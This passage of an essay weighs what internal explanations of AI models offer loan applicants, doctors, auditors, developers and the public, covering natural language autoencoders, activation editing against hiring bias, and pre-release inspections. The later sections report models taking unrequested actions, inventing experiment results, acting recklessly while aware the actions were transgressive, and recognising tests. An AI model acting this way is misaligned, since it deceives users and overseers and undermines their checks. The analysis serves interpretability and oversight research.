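The Court of Justice has ruled that a description of every step of a calculation is not an adequate explanation for the person concerned. An internal explanation, such as an attribution graph, is often a description of this kind. Even the toy bank's applicant could not understand "h2 is 2, with a weight of −4" without being told that h2 stands for a recent move.

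Someone has to label the features in plain words, a step Orgad and colleagues call "a critical bottleneck". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Researchers often have a language model write the labels. Bricken's team tested such labels by comparing features with single units, but that comparison doesn't measure how often a label is right.

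There are more direct figures for a newer method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model as a pair. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the original model's activity at one token and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activity. Training minimises the average of

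‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where *h* is the original activity, *V(h)* is the description and *R(V(h))* is the recovered activity. If the description omits something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so the verbaliser learns to include it. The finished pairs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activity.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser turns the toy applicant's activity, 12 for h1 and 2 for h2, into "a carpenter who has recently moved". If the reconstructor has learned to turn that description back into 12 and 2, the error is zero, even though the bank never asked about her job.

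Real descriptions contain such inventions too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an August 2026 post, cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In the descriptions, 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, meaning true of the text the model was reading, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people or things and 24 percent of claims about details.

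The post also reports an experiment with a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training the pair to recover the activity lowered the share of plausible claims from 21 to 7.6 percent. The experimenters then started another pair on deliberately false descriptions. This pair recovered 68 percent of the variation, against 70 percent for the normal pair, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Good recovery is therefore almost no evidence that the descriptions are true.

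The descriptions are partly connected to what the model does. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description that mentioned a planned rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and converted both versions back into activity. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activity changed the rhyme about half the time. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

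But an applicant needs the details. "Something to do with where you live" might not lead her to the mistake in her file, whereas "three years at your address" would. The bank could use the vague description to decide what to test, rerun her file with a longer address history, and tell her the result. She would then receive a counterfactual explanation in plain words, and only the bank's staff would have used the internal explanation.

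An internal explanation could be more useful to an applicant if the network had inferred something about her. The larger network imagined earlier, for instance, infers a recent move from several other facts. No single entry in her file accounts for that inference, and every entry may be correct. If the bank told her that its network had treated her as someone who had just moved, she could reply that she hadn't moved. She would still not know why the bank penalises people who move.

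### The loan officer and the doctor

People who use a model's output at work have to decide whether to follow it in each case. Orgad and colleagues say that a radiologist needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that a map of the pixels that mattered doesn't show this. An internal explanation could, as the internal features for preeclampsia in Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrate. Orgad and colleagues also cite work suggesting that patching can show when a model relies too much on a patient's demographic details. A doctor who learned this about a prediction would have a good reason to discount it.

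She would still need evidence about the patient that she could check herself, which in experiments on reliance has often been more useful than an account of the model. She would also need to notice that something was wrong. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI systems that were racially biased. Even when the bias was only moderate, participants followed the system's recommendations up to 90 percent of the time, so people in their position probably need a warning more than a diagram of the model.

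Research on the insides of models may supply the warning. Orgad and colleagues mention methods that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is likely to be wrong, or whether a case is unlike those it was trained on. A hospital could send those cases to a second doctor. Neither doctor would have to understand the network, and the hospital could test the warnings as it tests its medical instruments. This seems a more promising use of the research than explaining each output, although it would satisfy a reliabilist like Durán more than someone who wants to know the reasons for a diagnosis.

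The most successful clinical example that Orgad and colleagues give hardly involves looking inside a network. Prenosil and colleagues combined GPT-4 with rule-based expert systems to extract data from clinical records, and radiologists felt able to use the result because they could check it. This success appears to be due mostly to the readable rules, as Rudin would have predicted.

### The auditor and the court

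An auditor wants to know how a system treats many people and whether the deployer's claims about it are true. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how much of this an auditor can learn from outside the system and what access to its internals adds.

They had language models screen candidates for job interviews. Some tests used real résumés from information technology. They varied the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and compared how often the model recommended an interview. Each prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

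With simple prompts, the instructions against bias kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these changes, the gaps reached 12 percent. Mistral Small's gap, for example, rose from 2 percent to 11 percent under the same instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

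The models' written reasoning revealed none of this. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models for keywords and had another model read it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

Next, they tried to remove the bias by editing the models' internal activity. They ran each model on artificial scenarios about people of different races or genders, and averaged the activity for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, adjusted for how much each unit varies, gave them a direction associated with race or gender. While the model screened candidates, they moved its activity along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. In symbols,

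v′ = v − (v·u − b) u,

where *v* is the original activity, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v·u* is the activity's position along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint.

For an example with two units, suppose the direction for race is 0.6 on the first unit and 0.8 on the second, and the two groups' average positions along it are 7 and 3, so the midpoint is 5. A candidate who activates both units at 5 has the position 0.6·5 + 0.8·5 = 7. To move her to the midpoint, the edit subtracts twice the direction, which leaves activities of 3.8 and 3.4. The edit doesn't change any information at right angles to the direction.

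After editing, the gaps were below 2.5 percent in every test and usually below 1 percent. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Editing also worked on résumés where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or at a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Graduates of the two universities may differ in more than race, so a gap between them could reflect prestige or academic focus, and an auditor would find it hard to rule this out from the models' decisions alone. But the direction came from separate data about race, and removing it removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models were treating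 the university as a sign of race. An auditor could test in the same way whether a bank's network treats a short time at an address as a sign of foreign origin.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the direction may also represent other things that correlated with race in the artificial scenarios. Karvonen and Marks fixed the bias but didn't find out why the models favoured Black and female candidates. They suspected the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, but the bias remained when they deleted that language.

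Orgad and colleagues would want to know whether ordinary methods work just as well, since one benchmark found that prompting and retraining often steer models better than internal methods. In Karvonen and Marks's study, editing clearly beat prompting, but they did not compare it with retraining. Prompting was also weak in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting even after an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

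### Who can open the model?

Outsiders can find gaps like these without a model's weights. Karvonen and Marks tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only from outside. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between older and newer models. An audit of last year's model may therefore be misleading about this year's. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires some employers to commission audits of automated hiring tools, as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

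But Karvonen and Marks could inspect or edit internal activity only in four models whose developers had published the weights. Outsiders studying such models can use the website Neuronpedia (2026), which offers tools for tracing and changing internal features, and more than five terabytes of recorded activity and explanations. If a bank uses a model with published weights, an independent researcher who knows the bank's prompts and any retraining it has done could examine much the same system.

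She depends on the developer if the model is closed. Orgad and colleagues find this awkward, because worries about the most powerful models motivate much of the research, and outsiders often can't look inside those models.

A court could try to avoid the problem by inspecting a model in confidence, as the Court of Justice expects judges to do with trade secrets. But a bank that rents a language model over the internet has no weights to hand over, so the court would also need some power over the developer.

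Even an auditor with the weights might be unable to show that a model lacks a particular mechanism. Regulators sometimes want to verify that a model does *not* contain a dangerous mechanism, and Orgad and colleagues call this problem "largely unsolved", even for open models. A bank that says its network never uses race is making a similar claim. An auditor who finds no example of the network using race hasn't confirmed the bank's claim, although one good example would refute it.

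### The developer

Developers have the most obvious use for internal explanations. They have the model's weights and the expertise to study them, they often want to understand the mechanisms themselves, and they can change what they find. They can also work with a rough description of those mechanisms, because they can check it.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its internal activity and found repeated suggestions that the user's real first language was Russian. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The prompt gave little support for these suggestions, so a reader comparing them with the text might have judged them implausible, but they were useful because they described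 the model's mistake. The researchers also didn't have to trust the descriptions, because they could check the training data.

Developers also inspect the insides of models before releasing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, reports one such inspection of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic assessed the model's alignment, roughly whether it acts as its developers intend, mainly by testing its behaviour. It used the internal inspection to help decide whether it could rely on those tests, since a clever model might hide its intentions from testers.

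In the inspection, a Claude model used a natural language autoencoder to examine transcripts, most of them from an early version, that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as worrying. It looked for places where the inspected model's internal activity differed from what that model had written, and people then reviewed groups of its findings. In some cases, the inspected model had taken an action nobody had asked for while internally representing the user as having approved it. In others, it had written at length about whether to do something harmful, although the readouts suggested it had already decided to.

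Anthropic judged that these problems were consistent with what it had seen in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. It did raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, from "very low" to "low", but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, not the readouts.

This is a real but modest use of internal explanations in an important decision. The inspection covered behaviour that monitoring had already caught, so it was a poor way to find problems that monitoring had missed. Anthropic was also judging its own product with its own tool, and it did not say what finding would have been serious enough to delay the release.

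### The public

Citizens need to know what a system is for, who authorised it, which groups do badly under it, and whether officials follow proper procedures. A true internal explanation provides almost none of this. If every citizen could read the toy network, they would know that moving house lowers a person's score by 4 points a year, but not who decided to collect address histories or why.

Research into models' internals could still help the public indirectly, by letting experts check what companies and governments say. Orgad and colleagues argue that its value for policy depends on whether it supports practical measures such as audits, in a form that people outside the field can follow. Corrêa and Mönig's *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) includes a similar call for developers to report a system's capabilities, limitations and possible biases openly.

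At present the public mostly gets a developer's own account. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI safety centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula assessed how open and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, but didn't evaluate the models themselves. That check is sensible, but a citizen who reads about internal readouts in a system card still has to take the developer's word for them.

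### The demands compared

| Who | What they need | What a true internal explanation supplies | What is still missing | What else can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The facts, rule and reasons behind her own decision, in plain words | Sometimes, an inference about her that isn't in her file | Accurate wording, and a reason for the rule | Her file, counterfactuals, a justification from the deployer |
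| Official or doctor | Grounds for following or overriding this output | What the model relied on in this case | Independent evidence about the case | Evidence she can check, tested warnings of likely errors |
| Auditor or court | How the system treats different groups, and whether the deployer's account is true | Evidence of hidden proxies, and a way to test a claimed cause | Often the weights, and always proof that the search missed nothing | Paired applications, outcome statistics, the deployer's records |
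| Developer | The cause of a fault and a way to fix it | Suggestions about the cause, and parts to edit | Assurance that no other fault remains | Tests of behaviour, inspection of training data |
| The public | The system's aims, authority and effects | Very little directly | Reasons, and independent confirmation | Published aims, records of who decided what, outside audits |

### Causes, rules and reasons

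Most of these people are asking for rules or reasons, not just causes, and a model's internal mechanisms can sometimes give them rules. The toy bank's one-sentence rule follows from its mechanism by algebra, and Olah's team could put the curve circuit's algorithm into a few sentences. An explanation of a single refusal follows only one path through the network, so it isn't a rule, but researchers who understood enough paths could state the rule for at least part of what the network does. They are a long way from doing this for a whole language model, mainly because there is so much to explain and their methods leave so much out. Better methods might change that.

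The conclusion is right about reasons in the sense of justification, and better methods won't change that. The bank could know everything about h2 and still not know whether it may charge people for moving. Likewise, Karvonen and Marks could find a direction for race inside a model, but their experiments couldn't show whether an employer ought to aim for equal interview rates.

Still, a bank can't defend a penalty it doesn't know about, so an explanation of causes is often the first step towards a justification.

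### Checking the stated reasons

The hiring experiments only partly support another conclusion, that we need internal explanations to check whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. They show that stated reasons need checking, since the models' written reasoning left out race and gender every time. But Karvonen and Marks discovered the omission by changing names on résumés, without looking inside the models.

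Internal evidence adds more when the question is whether a false statement was a mistake. In one case from Anthropic's September system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported, "In my runs v2 wins decisively". It couldn't run code in that session, so a careful reader could tell that there had been no runs. According to the description of its internal activity, it "never actually ran it in the session" and was making up the experiment. If that description is accurate, the model wasn't confused about what it had done. Anthropic had similarly reported that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

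Outside tests also depend on the model behaving as it does in ordinary use. Karvonen and Marks found that a model could pass a simple test and fail a realistic one. The problem is worse if the model recognises tests. Anthropic reports that in 43 percent of transcripts from its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. The blogger cheema (2026), discussing these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

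That complaint is fair, because even a correct readout can leave the important question unanswered. But without the readouts, the testers would have known only about the cases in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Internal evidence seems necessary for models like this, at least until someone finds a reliable way to make tests indistinguishable from real use. The argument is weak for an ordinary credit network, which gives a file the same score whoever submits it.

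Neither kind of test can reveal the deployer's motives. If the toy bank says it penalises recent movers because they repay less reliably, inspecting h2 can confirm that the penalty exists. To find out whether that was the bank's reason when it adopted the model, or one it thought of after the applicant complained, an auditor would have to read the bank's minutes and ask its staff.
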